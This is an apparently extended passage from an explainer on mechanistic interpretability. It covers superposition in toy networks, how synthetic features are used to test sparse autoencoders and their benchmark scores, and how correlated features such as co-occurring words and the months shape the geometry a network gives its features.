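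In the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the weights from inputs to neurons fell into two groups, one near 0.34 and one near −0.02. Each feature had large weights to between five and seven neurons. Each neuron had large weights from ten to twelve features, so every neuron was polysemantic, but each feature had its own combination of neurons, which works like a code word. To test this, they took the activations that one feature produced and moved them to the neurons of another feature with a code word of the same length. In every case, the second feature's output was the strongest.

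Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced all the weights into the neurons with two values, one for neurons in the code word and one for the rest, and computed the output weights from these with a standard formula and one scaling factor. The loss rose by only 13%. They then replaced the learned code words with invented ones. If the new code words had little overlap and used all neurons equally, the loss was 12% above that of the trained network. As in the experiment by Jermyn and colleagues, it seems to matter little which neurons represent a feature. But no invented code matched the trained network exactly. The gap comes from small differences between individual weights, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have only partly explained.

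## Synthetic features as a test of feature-finding methods

Researchers also use synthetic features to test the methods that search for features in real networks. They mix known features into artificial activations, give only the activations to a sparse autoencoder or another method, and compare the directions it returns with the true ones.

Experimenters can generate synthetic activations without training a network. They usually give each feature a random direction of length 1, draw sparse feature strengths for each sample, and add up the directions, weighted by strength. The linear representation hypothesis is true of such data by construction, so if a method does badly on them, the reason can't be that the features aren't directions.

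### Scoring a list of directions

Most recovery scores start from cosine similarity. Suppose the true features are "cat", "car" and "tree", with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). They are perpendicular only to keep the arithmetic short. An autoencoder with three units returns (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.71, 0.71) and (0.96, 0, 0.28). The first unit has found "cat", the second mixes cars and trees, and the third is nearly a copy of the first. All the directions have length 1, so the similarity of two directions is the sum of the products of their entries:

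| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |
| car | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| tree | 0 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

*Mean max cosine similarity* averages the highest number in each row. Here those numbers are 1, 0.71 and 0.71, so the score is about 0.8. This is generous, because "car" and "tree" are both matched to the same unit.

*One-to-one matching* lets each unit count for only one feature. It pairs features with units so that the total similarity is as high as possible, here cat with unit 1, car with unit 2 and tree with unit 3. The score drops to (1 + 0.71 + 0.28)/3 = 0.66. Researchers also count the features whose similarity to some unit is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, only "cat" passes, so the autoencoder has recovered one feature out of three.

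A unit can have the right direction and still fire on the wrong samples, so a separate score, F1, measures how well its firing matches a feature's presence. Suppose that cars and trees each appear in 100 of 1,000 samples, and both appear in 10 of them. If unit 2 fires whenever either is present, it fires on 190 samples. These include all 100 samples with cars, so its *recall* as a car detector is 1. But only 100 of the 190 contain cars, so its *precision* is 0.53. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.69.

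None of these scores can be computed for a language model, because they all require the true list of features. Researchers can still measure *explained variance*, which is 1 if the autoencoder reproduces the activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always returning their average. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the autoencoder found the true features. In the cat+car example, three units with the directions of cat+car, cat−car and car−cat can reproduce every mixture of cats and cars exactly, but none has a similarity above 0.71 with either true feature. The limit on active units is supposed to rule this out, because a picture with only a cat needs two of these units but would need only one "cat" unit. Synthetic data can test whether the limit is strong enough in practice.

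### The first recovery tests

Early results were encouraging. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge described a test in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They placed 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained a simple ReLU autoencoder with a penalty on the total activation of its units.

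Sharkey and his coauthors had thought the autoencoder might reproduce the activations well while learning the wrong directions. To their slight surprise, it found nearly all the true ones. The penalty had to be between about 0.03 and 0.3. The autoencoder could have up to eight times as many units as there were features, although having more units required a stronger penalty.

Conjecture also warned that reconstruction error could not identify a good autoencoder, because a penalty that was too weak gave low error but wrong directions. The researchers therefore looked for signs of recovery that they could check without knowing the true features, such as whether autoencoders of different sizes find the same directions. They reasoned that agreement suggests the directions are correct, since there are many possible wrong sets and only one right one. On a small language model, the results of these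 checks looked quite different from those on the toy data.

*Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* successfully repeated the synthetic part and mentions two further replications, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, so the finding was solid. But the test used only two features per dimension, which made it much easier than the task researchers later gave sparse autoencoders, which often have 32 or more features per dimension.

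### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the test harder by representing 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active in each sample, independently of one another, and their strengths varied moderately around 1. The researchers gave the autoencoders the correct numbers in advance, with 3,200 units and a target of 20 active units.

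They tested four types of autoencoder, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active units:

- **TopK** keeps the 20 most active units in every sample.
- **BatchTopK** keeps an average of 20 across a batch of samples, so one sample can use 25 and another 15.
- **JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each unit, below which the unit stays silent.
- **Matryoshka** also has to reproduce the activations using only the first part of its list, much like the ordered autoencoder that Haque and colleagues used on antibodies.

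In the first setting, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would consider reasonable, but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a unit with a similarity above 0.8 for 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's hard limit. The other types can use extra units on samples that are difficult to reproduce, which allows more solutions with the wrong directions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not run an experiment to isolate the cause. TopK's limit apparently helped training find the right directions even though it doesn't quite match the data. The number of active features varies from sample to sample, mostly between 15 and 25, so BatchTopK's flexible limit is a closer match.

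In the second setting, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four types now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Rare features contribute so little to the average error that leaving them out barely increases it. This is a problem for anyone looking for a rare but important feature in a language model, because explained variance would hardly change if the autoencoder missed it.

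A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how much the features interfere with one another. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so twenty active features of strength 1 add interference of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 to the reading of any other feature. By chance, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will then read above 1, the strength of a typical active feature. Even an autoencoder with all the correct directions would often activate the wrong units if it relied on these readings. TopK's success in the first setting shows that the directions can still be found, but the other types' failures may be weaker evidence of how they would perform on easier data.

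### Partly random autoencoders on a language model

Korznikov and colleagues then asked whether the scores researchers use on real models would reveal such a failure. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They froze the units' directions at their random starting values in one version, and the weights that determine when a unit fires in another. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

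The table gives the results for BatchTopK. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that tries to recognise a property, such as the language of a text, from a single unit. Guessing would give 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing the units can alter one fact about a subject without affecting others. For example, after an edit to "Paris", the model should place the city in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

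| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random firing weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions also worked nearly as well for the autoencoder with restricted directions as for the fully trained one (0.88 compared with 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

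That conclusion holds up, but calling the directions "random" could mislead, because the restricted autoencoder may have learned a good deal about the features. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions overlap by only about 0.02, so 0.6 would be a strong resemblance. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to a true feature. Under that limit, the editing score fell slightly, to 0.68, and explained variance to 0.69.

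The versions with completely random parts are better evidence, and they were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. They did surprisingly well at probing, but with over 70,000 units to choose from, some unit will probably correlate with almost any property, even if its direction is untrained. Across all models and layers, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

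### Correlated features in a hierarchy

Independent random features differ from a language model's features in several ways. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger test with some of the missing structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The most common feature is active in 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%.

Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. In a tree, a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent "dog" is, and "dog" only if "animal" is. Features with the same parent exclude one another, so an animal can't be a dog and a bird at once. The features are also weakly correlated, because the program draws correlated, normally distributed numbers for each sample, one per feature, and activates every feature whose number exceeds that feature's threshold. A higher threshold makes a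 feature rarer.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend autoencoders with 4,096 units, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect that autoencoders for language models are always too small as well. They trained five types on 200 million samples each, and several problems known from language models appeared:

- Matryoshka autoencoders had the best directions and the best F1, although they were poor at reconstruction.
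- Even the best F1, about 0.88, was well below the 0.97 of ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels.
- Allowing more active units raised recall but lowered precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally well.

Ordinary classifiers did better than the autoencoders, so the information was in the activations and easy to read with labels. Interference alone therefore does not explain the autoencoders' errors. In a language model, an autoencoder might also lack a good unit for a property because the model does not represent that property as a single direction.

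The fifth type, Matching Pursuit, had the best reconstruction of all five but poor directions and a low F1, a combination nobody had explained before. Other autoencoders compute all their units' values from the original activations at once. A Matching Pursuit autoencoder picks the unit whose direction best matches the activations, subtracts that unit's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left.

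To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between the same features by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256. As the overlap grew, explained variance fell for the other types of autoencoder. For Matching Pursuit it rose, even though the match with the true features got worse. They conclude that the method exploits accidental overlaps. After each subtraction, it can select any unit that reduces the remaining error, whether or not the corresponding feature is present. This may be why simpler autoencoders have been hard to beat, even though a more flexible method should in theory be better at identifying which features are active.

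The two studies found different autoencoder types to be best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka had the lowest mean max cosine similarity, at 0.31 with 20 active units. TopK again did best, with 0.64 at 20 active units and 0.83 at 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include plain TopK in their comparison, and they used one-to-one matching and their own training settings. The results therefore don't directly contradict each other, but a ranking from one synthetic test may change with the score or settings, even on the same data.

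### Which common scores track recovery

Researchers have to rely on indirect scores for language models, so it would help to know which scores rise when recovery improves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined this for SAEBench, the most widely used set of such scores. He trained 35 autoencoders of five types, with seven different numbers of active units, on SynthSAEBench. He added three deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one built from the true features.

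Chanin created synthetic versions of three scores. *Sparse probing* is the probing score described above, here with up to 16 units. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the units most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for related classes still work. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that relies on a misleading property, such as gender when identifying doctors. It removes the units most associated with that property and measures how much of the bias disappears.

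The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the autoencoders agreed with the ranking by one-to-one matching. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

| Score (number of units used or removed) | Fewest units | Middle | Most units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

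Sparse probing was the only one of the three to track recovery reasonably well throughout. As a control, Chanin tested features too rare for the autoencoders to have learned. Sparse probing scores for these had little or no positive relation to recovery, as they should. TPP, by contrast, agreed with recovery better on features the autoencoders had probably not learned, so it seems to measure something other than recovery.

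With 500 units removed, SCR gave better autoencoders lower scores. Even with the standard 10 units removed, it ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, TPP and SCR scores both fell during training when 500 units were removed, as if training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either metric.

Sparse probing is also limited, because it can identify a poor autoencoder but barely distinguishes between good ones. With 16 units, almost every trained autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their one-to-one matching scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A newer version of the score uses 113 data sets instead of 5. It was the most reliable score that Chanin tested on Gemma, but it too struggled to separate variants of a single type. Synthetic data cannot validate the automatic description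 score, which needs real text, or the editing score, which needs a real model to edit.

Chanin also damaged an autoencoder for Gemma by shuffling the directions among its units. The editing score, which depends on the directions, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Sparse probing and the description score did not change because they depend only on when a unit fires, so a high score on either is not evidence that a unit's direction is correct.

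An autoencoder with entirely random weights and the same number of active units did worse than the trained one on all six scores. This is consistent with the findings of Korznikov and colleagues, whose autoencoders were only partly random and could learn to make good use of their random parts. Training clearly improves the scores, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from finding the right features. The fully random autoencoder still reached 0.74 on sparse probing, compared with 0.86 for the trained one. Without that comparison, someone could mistake 0.74 for a weak but meaningful result.

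### From synthetic activations to language models

The synthetic tests show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without recovering the underlying features. It can explain 71% of the variance and miss nine features in ten, or explain more variance precisely because its directions are worse. Good reconstruction does not imply recovery in language models either, because explained variance is the same measure when the activations are real.

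It does not follow that autoencoders miss nine in ten of a language model's features. That figure depends on how many features there are, how often they occur and how much they overlap, and nobody knows these numbers for a real model. The three tests make very different assumptions. The last column applies the earlier rough calculation to each, with a strength of 1 for every active feature:

| Test | Features | Dimensions | Active at a time | Typical interference |
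|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 |

Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, since most types of sparse autoencoder fail even when features are independent. That is likely if added correlations are the only change, but real activations may also be less crowded than their synthetic ones. Their results also show that success on synthetic data guarantees little about real models. TopK recovered nearly every feature in their first synthetic setting, but on Gemma its partly random versions were again competitive with the fully trained one. They describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

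Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a more hopeful conclusion from similar failures. Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a simple direction, and sparse autoencoders still make mistakes, so at least part of the problem lies in their design and training. This weakens the common defence that they disappoint on language models because the models' features may not be simple directions. Researchers can work on the design and training, and use synthetic data to check whether a change has helped. One objection is that an autoencoder with 4,096 units cannot represent 16,384 features separately, so some mixing is inevitable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that language models pose the same problem, and that a good method should recover some features cleanly even if it has too few units for the rest. They still recommend confirming any improvement on real models, because their data may lack properties that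 nobody has thought to include.

Researchers have already fixed one failure in this way. Some units of a sparse autoencoder never fire. With identical settings, the share of these dead units was close to zero for GPT-2 but 72% for the protein model AlphaFold 3. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traced this to activations that lie far from zero on average. If one number in the activations is always about 1,000 and a unit starts with a weight of −0.01 for it, that number alone adds −10 to the unit's sum. The other numbers vary too little to make up for it, so the unit never fires, and training cannot easily correct its weights.

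Simon and colleagues confirmed the cause of dead units using synthetic activations whose average they could shift. The further the average was from zero, relative to the variation between samples, the more units were dead at the start of training. The same ratio predicted the share of dead units across 454 combinations of real models and layers. For AlphaFold 3, subtracting the average from the activations before training reduced the share of units that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. For ESM3, another protein model, an autoencoder trained this way found more known biological concepts than one trained without the subtraction that had four times as many units.

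## Where independent features mislead

In natural data, features often occur together. A picture that contains fur usually also contains ears, and a passage that mentions Christmas is more likely to mention December. Most toy models leave out these correlations. The earlier example of two features in one dimension shows how much they can matter.

### Two features that always occur together

As before, both features are equally important, and an active feature has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. But now the features are either both active, with probability p, or both zero. Their strengths are still independent, so one can be 0.7 while the other is 0.2. The arithmetic below uses the same steps as the calculation for independent features, but it does not come from a published paper.

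With opposed directions, W = [1, −1], each output is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths whenever the pair is active. The average square of the smaller strength is 1/6, so

loss with opposed directions = 2 × p/6 = p/3.

Rare independent features seldom collide like this, but these two collide every time they appear.

If the network drops one feature, the loss is the variance of that feature. The other feature makes no difference to it, so the result is the same as before:

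loss when dropping one = p/3 − p²/4.

The network can also store both features along one shared direction, with W = [0.71, 0.71]. Both outputs are then the average of the two strengths. For 0.7 and 0.2, each output is 0.45, which is wrong by 0.25, or half the difference between the strengths. The average square of the difference is 1/6, so the average squared error is 1/24 for each output, and

loss with a shared direction = 2 × p/24 = p/12.

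For features that are active in 10% of samples, the losses are:

| | Independent features | Features that always occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed directions | 0.0033 | 0.0333 |
| Dropping one | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |
| One shared direction | 0.0308 | 0.0083 |

Each feature has the same frequency, strengths and importance in both columns. The only change is that the features now occur together, which makes the best option for independent features the worst. The shared direction has the lowest loss for every p below 1. At p = 1 it ties with dropping a feature, because two features that are always active are independent again.

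Each feature's share of a dimension, Dᵢ, does not distinguish the opposed pair from the merged one. It is 1/2 in both because the formula squares the overlaps, which removes their sign.

### One feature or two

Whether the merged direction represents one feature or two depends on the definition. The experimenter specified two. The correct output also depends on the difference between them, and discarding that difference accounts for the entire loss of p/12. With a second dimension, the network could restore both features perfectly, so a larger network could reduce its loss by keeping them apart. The test that Engels and colleagues use for irreducible features also gives two, because it covers only inputs on which the pair is active, and the two strengths are independent on those inputs.

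But someone who defines features as the variables of this network's algorithm would find only one, because the layer holds the sum of the two strengths and no later step can separate them. If the two features were fur and ears, "animal" might be a good name for the direction. Cat+car seemed to be a mixture of two features because the network was supposed to represent each separately, whereas here the network represents only the sum.

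Elhage and colleagues saw such merging in their 2022 experiments. They trained networks with two dimensions on six features in three pairs. As in the calculation, the features in a pair were always active together but had independent strengths. When the features were rare, their columns formed a hexagon, with the two members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, the pairs collapsed one after another:

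| Chance that a feature is active (approximate) | Pairs that collapsed into one direction |
|---|---|
| Up to 5% | None |
| 5% to 15% | One |
| 15% to 20% | Two |
| 25% to 50% | All three |
| Above 50% | The whole solution resembles principal component analysis |

When a pair with strengths a and b collapses, the network keeps the pair's principal component, (a + b)/√2, and loses (a − b)/√2. The rare pairs could avoid this because two columns in a plane, unlike on a line, can point in similar directions without coinciding, so the network keeps some of the difference between a and b.

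The networks generally put correlated features in perpendicular directions if there was room, side by side if there was not, and in a single direction if even that did not fit. They put features that never occurred together in opposite directions. In a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps were between features from different sets. If natural networks do the same, the features active on a particular kind of input may interfere with one another very little, and a simple method such as principal component analysis might be enough to study them there.

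### Ten thousand words as features

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) takes its correlations from real text. Its features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding prepositions and other very common words. Each feature has a value of 1 if its word occurs in a passage and 0 if it does not. A passage is 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and the training data contained about 1.6 million passages. The paper calls this setting Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS) because it records which words occur but not their order.

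The network is the same one-table model as before, so the columns of W show where it stores each feature. Researchers know exactly which words occur in each passage, as they would know the features in a toy model, but they did not invent the correlations between the words.

Correlations between words in text are richer than those between artificial pairs of features. In the pairs Elhage and colleagues studied, the sum and the difference both varied considerably, so a network that kept only the sum lost the information that distinguished the two features. In text, thousands of words vary together along far fewer directions, which roughly correspond to the passage's topic. A layer with a few hundred dimensions can therefore capture much of the variation without giving every word its own direction.

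### Interference that helps

Interference between independent features only makes the output worse, but it improves the output for two words that always occur together and share the direction W = [0.71, 0.71]. When both are present, each word contributes 0.5 to its own output and 0.5 to the other's, so each output has the correct value of 1. Without interference, each output would be 0.5.

Prieto and colleagues show that this holds more generally. If all the variation in the data fits into the available dimensions, the best network without a ReLU receives interference of exactly

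(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ

for feature i. Its own contribution is ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ, so the interference supplies precisely what is missing. They use the term *linear superposition* for features that overlap but that a linear method can still recover.

Real text fits only approximately, so some of the interference is still harmful. For the word "Beatles", one network used the helpful interference and filtered out the rest. The network barely restored "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but in real passages the output accounted for more than half of the variation in whether the word was present. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words brought the output closer to 1. When those other words occurred without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU kept the output low. "Christmas" was common enough for its output to reach 0.2 when it appeared alone, but it needed words such as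 "December" to come closer to 1.

This is a problem for tests that activate one feature at a time. Jermyn and colleagues scored neurons with such a test, which was reasonable because their features were independent. In BOWS, the same test would suggest that the network does not represent "Beatles", although the network usually restores the word better in its normal context.

### Narrow layers and weight decay

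Networks do not always use correlations in this way. Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features with correlations like those of the months. For each sample, a program picks a point on a circle, and features near that point are more likely to be active. When the compressed layer had fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the columns in a circle that reflected the correlations. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposed pairs instead and used the ReLU to remove the interference, as networks do with independent features. With 12 dimensions, the circle was gone and every feature had its own direction.

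The other influence is weight decay, a common addition to training that keeps weights small. If a network relies on ReLU to filter interference, each column needs a length of about 1, so the squared weights sum to roughly the number of stored features. The sum only needs to equal the number of dimensions if the network relies on correlations instead. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the sum is roughly 10,000 with ReLU filtering and 200 with correlations. Weight decay therefore favours relying on correlations, most strongly when the layer is narrow.

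The text data gave similar results. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. They appeared with three methods of drawing the high-dimensional columns on a page, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of any one method. A small transformer trained to list the words it had seen so far also developed clusters.

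Bricken and colleagues, among others, found that related features cluster in language models. Toy models with independent features do not predict this, because their columns tend to spread out to reduce interference. BOWS offers a simple explanation, since language models also train with weight decay on text in which related words occur together.

A word can fall in a sensible cluster even when the network represents it inaccurately. Words for which the output accounted for less than 30% of the variation still formed meaningful clusters. In the network with 200 dimensions, the science words divided into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The network could restore many of these words only partially, but it had positioned them according to the words they occur with.

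Longer passages also contain more related words, so a linear method can reproduce more of the network's output. Using 20-line passages therefore strengthens the effect that Prieto and colleagues set out to study. They found clusters again with ten-record passages from another collection of web text. However, BOWS can't be used to measure how strong the effect is in a language model, because a language model's input and task are different.

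### The circle of months

The months formed a circle in BOWS. In the Wikipedia text, "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August", and the other months follow the same pattern. Prieto and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the data's features for the 12 months, before training any network, and found a circle. The columns of W in a trained network with 1,000 dimensions were arranged in the same way.

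Seasonal words lay near the months they occur with, so "December" added to the output for "Christmas" when both were present. If a passage mentioned every month, the months' contributions nearly cancelled, so the network did not wrongly restore "Christmas". A linear method could recover 98% of the variation in the month features, even though no two of their columns were perpendicular.

As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the months stopped forming a circle and became nearly perpendicular to one another, but the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still had an ordered arrangement. Two groups of features in the same network can therefore be arranged in different ways.

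These results bear on the weekday circle in language models, which Engels and colleagues treat as a single feature with two dimensions. A similar circle can come from several ordinary features, each with its own direction, that a network has squeezed into a small space. This explanation would fit GPT-2, which has a weekday circle but cannot do weekday arithmetic. Even if the circle formed because of co-occurrence, it could still be useful for arithmetic in Mistral and Llama, where changing the position on the circle changed the answer.

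### Presence and value

Correlations cannot explain every circle. In modular addition, each pair of numbers occurs only once in the data, so 5 appears with 4 or 6 no more often than with any other number. The network arranges the numbers in circles because its computation uses their sines and cosines.

Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of features. A *presence-coding* feature indicates whether something, such as the word "cat", is present. A *value-coding* feature gives a quantity, such as an angle or a coordinate. If a layer has one direction for latitude and another for longitude, plotting its activations along them produces a map. The map gets its shape from the values, and it doesn't require superposition because the two directions can be perpendicular.

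They demonstrated this with the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. A network received two cities and had to choose which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. It never received the cities' coordinates, but subtracting them is an easy way to solve the task. A linear probe trained on some of the cities explained 98% of the variation in the coordinates of others.

To check that the networks used these values, the researchers kept only the value-coding directions and replaced everything else with its average. They then did the reverse:

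| Directions left intact | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding ones | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| All except the value-coding ones | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions made up less than a tenth of the total but were enough for most of the networks' accuracy, which is much better evidence than the shape of a plot.

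Amplifying a presence-coding feature makes the property more strongly present, but amplifying a value-coding feature, such as the cosine of an angle, changes the value it represents. Doubling a cosine of 0.5 gives 1, which is the cosine of a different angle, and doubling a cosine of 0.87 gives 1.74, which is not the cosine of any angle. Prieto and colleagues suggest that value-coding features may therefore be an exception to the stricter form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which scaling a direction scales the feature.

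When researchers find features arranged in a circle or a map in a network, they can compare the arrangement with how often the features occur together. If the data contain no matching correlations, compression is not a good explanation. But a match is not enough to show that compression is the cause. In ordinary text, for example, months occur together in a cyclic pattern, and their order is also useful for answering questions, so either could explain a circle. Separating these two causes in a language model is still an open problem.

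### Agreement between separately trained networks

Correlations may also make different networks arrange their features in the same way. If all features are independent and equally important, swapping any two of them gives an equally good solution, so chance largely decides which features end up close together. When features are correlated, many of these swaps change how good the solution is.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in small networks trained to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. The networks represented the classes in a layer with a third as many dimensions as there were classes. For each condition, the researchers trained ten networks with different random seeds and compared all 45 pairs.

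For each network, they listed the cosine similarity of every pair of class vectors, then calculated the correlation between two networks' lists. A correlation of 1 means the relative pattern of overlaps is the same in both networks, and 0 means one network's pattern doesn't help predict the other's.

| Correlations in the input | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
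|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| In pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Correlating features in pairs helped only a little in the larger networks, probably because this doesn't determine how the pairs are arranged. With global correlations, the networks agreed closely at every size.

Toy models with independent features may therefore make the arrangement of features in a natural network seem more arbitrary than it is. But greater agreement between networks doesn't always help researchers find features. If two unrelated features shared a neuron by chance, they would probably not share one in another network, and a researcher could use that difference to identify the mixture. Elhage and colleagues considered this idea but pointed out that correlations strongly influence which features a network groups together. The same mixture could then recur across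 networks, so a recurring neuron would not necessarily represent a single feature.

### Incidental and structural interference

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features share dimensions. *Incidental* interference occurs when unrelated features, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", share space because they rarely appear together. *Structural* interference occurs when features share space because the relationship between them matters, as it may for the days of the week. A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo both kinds by returning a list of separate directions, but the list does not include how they are arranged.

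Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis. The matrix of overlaps, WᵀW, reveals the two groups if it lists each group's features together. With thousands of features in an arbitrary order, the groups would be hard to spot. They therefore use F = WWᵀ, which doesn't depend on the order of the features.

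In the example, multiplying by F makes every vector in the triangle's plane 3/2 times as long and every vector along the third axis twice as long, without changing their direction. These factors are eigenvalues, and the vectors that share one form an eigenspace. Here each eigenvalue equals the number of features per dimension, since three features share two dimensions in the triangle and two share one in the opposed pair. For a column of length 1, Dᵢ is 1 divided by the eigenvalue, which gives the familiar 2/3 for a triangle and 1/2 for a pair.

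Ivanov and colleagues proved that if the values of Dᵢ add up to exactly the number of dimensions, each feature lies in a single eigenspace. They also trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. The sum was close to the number of dimensions in every network, although a few features spread over several eigenspaces when features were very rare. They verified this condition only in toy models, so they do not know how completely the method would describe a language model.

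F shows how features are arranged but not why. Elhage and colleagues' networks also formed triangles and opposed pairs, even though their features were independent and had no relationship to represent. The weights of these networks could have the same eigenvalues as the weights for rock, paper and scissors. The 3,200 networks were also trained on independent features, so researchers cannot use them to test whether the method identifies structural interference. To identify it, researchers would need to know how the features occur together or what the network does with them.

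### Assuming the features in question

Researchers disagree about whether natural networks contain separate features that correspond to directions. One objection to all of these toy models is that they assume such features exist, because each model starts with a list of them. Experiments on a toy model therefore cannot show that a language model has similar features.

The usual reply is that toy models test what would follow if such features existed. This is a fair defence of the original experiments. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network would store more features than it has dimensions, and they knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration. They found that networks can do this after ordinary training. They also wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

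A conditional prediction is also informative when it is wrong. If language models stored sparse, independent features the way the toy models do, related features would not cluster. They do cluster, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Prieto and colleagues obtained clusters by changing the correlations between features while keeping the linear directions. Clusters are therefore not evidence against linear directions, though this result doesn't prove that language models use them.

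The reply is much weaker when researchers see something in a language model and infer that it has the same cause as in a toy model. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, and circles can come from co-occurrence or from a calculation. Researchers can use a toy model to show that a cause is sufficient, but they still have to rule out the alternatives in the network they want to explain.

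The same objection applies to BOWS, which treats words as the features by definition. One could describe a network with 200 dimensions as storing thousands of words, many of them badly, or as storing at most 200 topics and guessing which words go with them. The result for "Beatles" fits the second description, because the word alone has almost no effect and related words have a large one. Choosing between the descriptions is the same problem as with the merged pair, on a larger scale, and knowing exactly which words are in every passage does not settle it.

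### Between toy data and natural data

Experimenters can choose from several settings that are more realistic than independent features but still provide some ground truth:

| Setting | What the experimenter knows | What is more realistic than in the simplest toy models |
|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench | Every feature's value and direction | Features form hierarchies and are correlated, though no network learned them |
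| BOWS | Which words are in each passage | The correlations come from real text |
| Modular addition and city directions | The correct answers and a set of values that would produce them | The network has to find useful values itself |
| Board games | The position after every move | The network has to infer the position from the moves |
| Networks compiled from programs | The program's variables and where the weights store them | The network carries out a complete algorithm |
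| Sequences from a known process | The hidden state behind each symbol | The network has to infer the state from the sequence |

Board games are an attractive compromise. Even if a network receives only a list of moves, a simple program can reconstruct the position after each move and calculate any property of it. The games can come from human players, so the correlations between properties need not be artificial.

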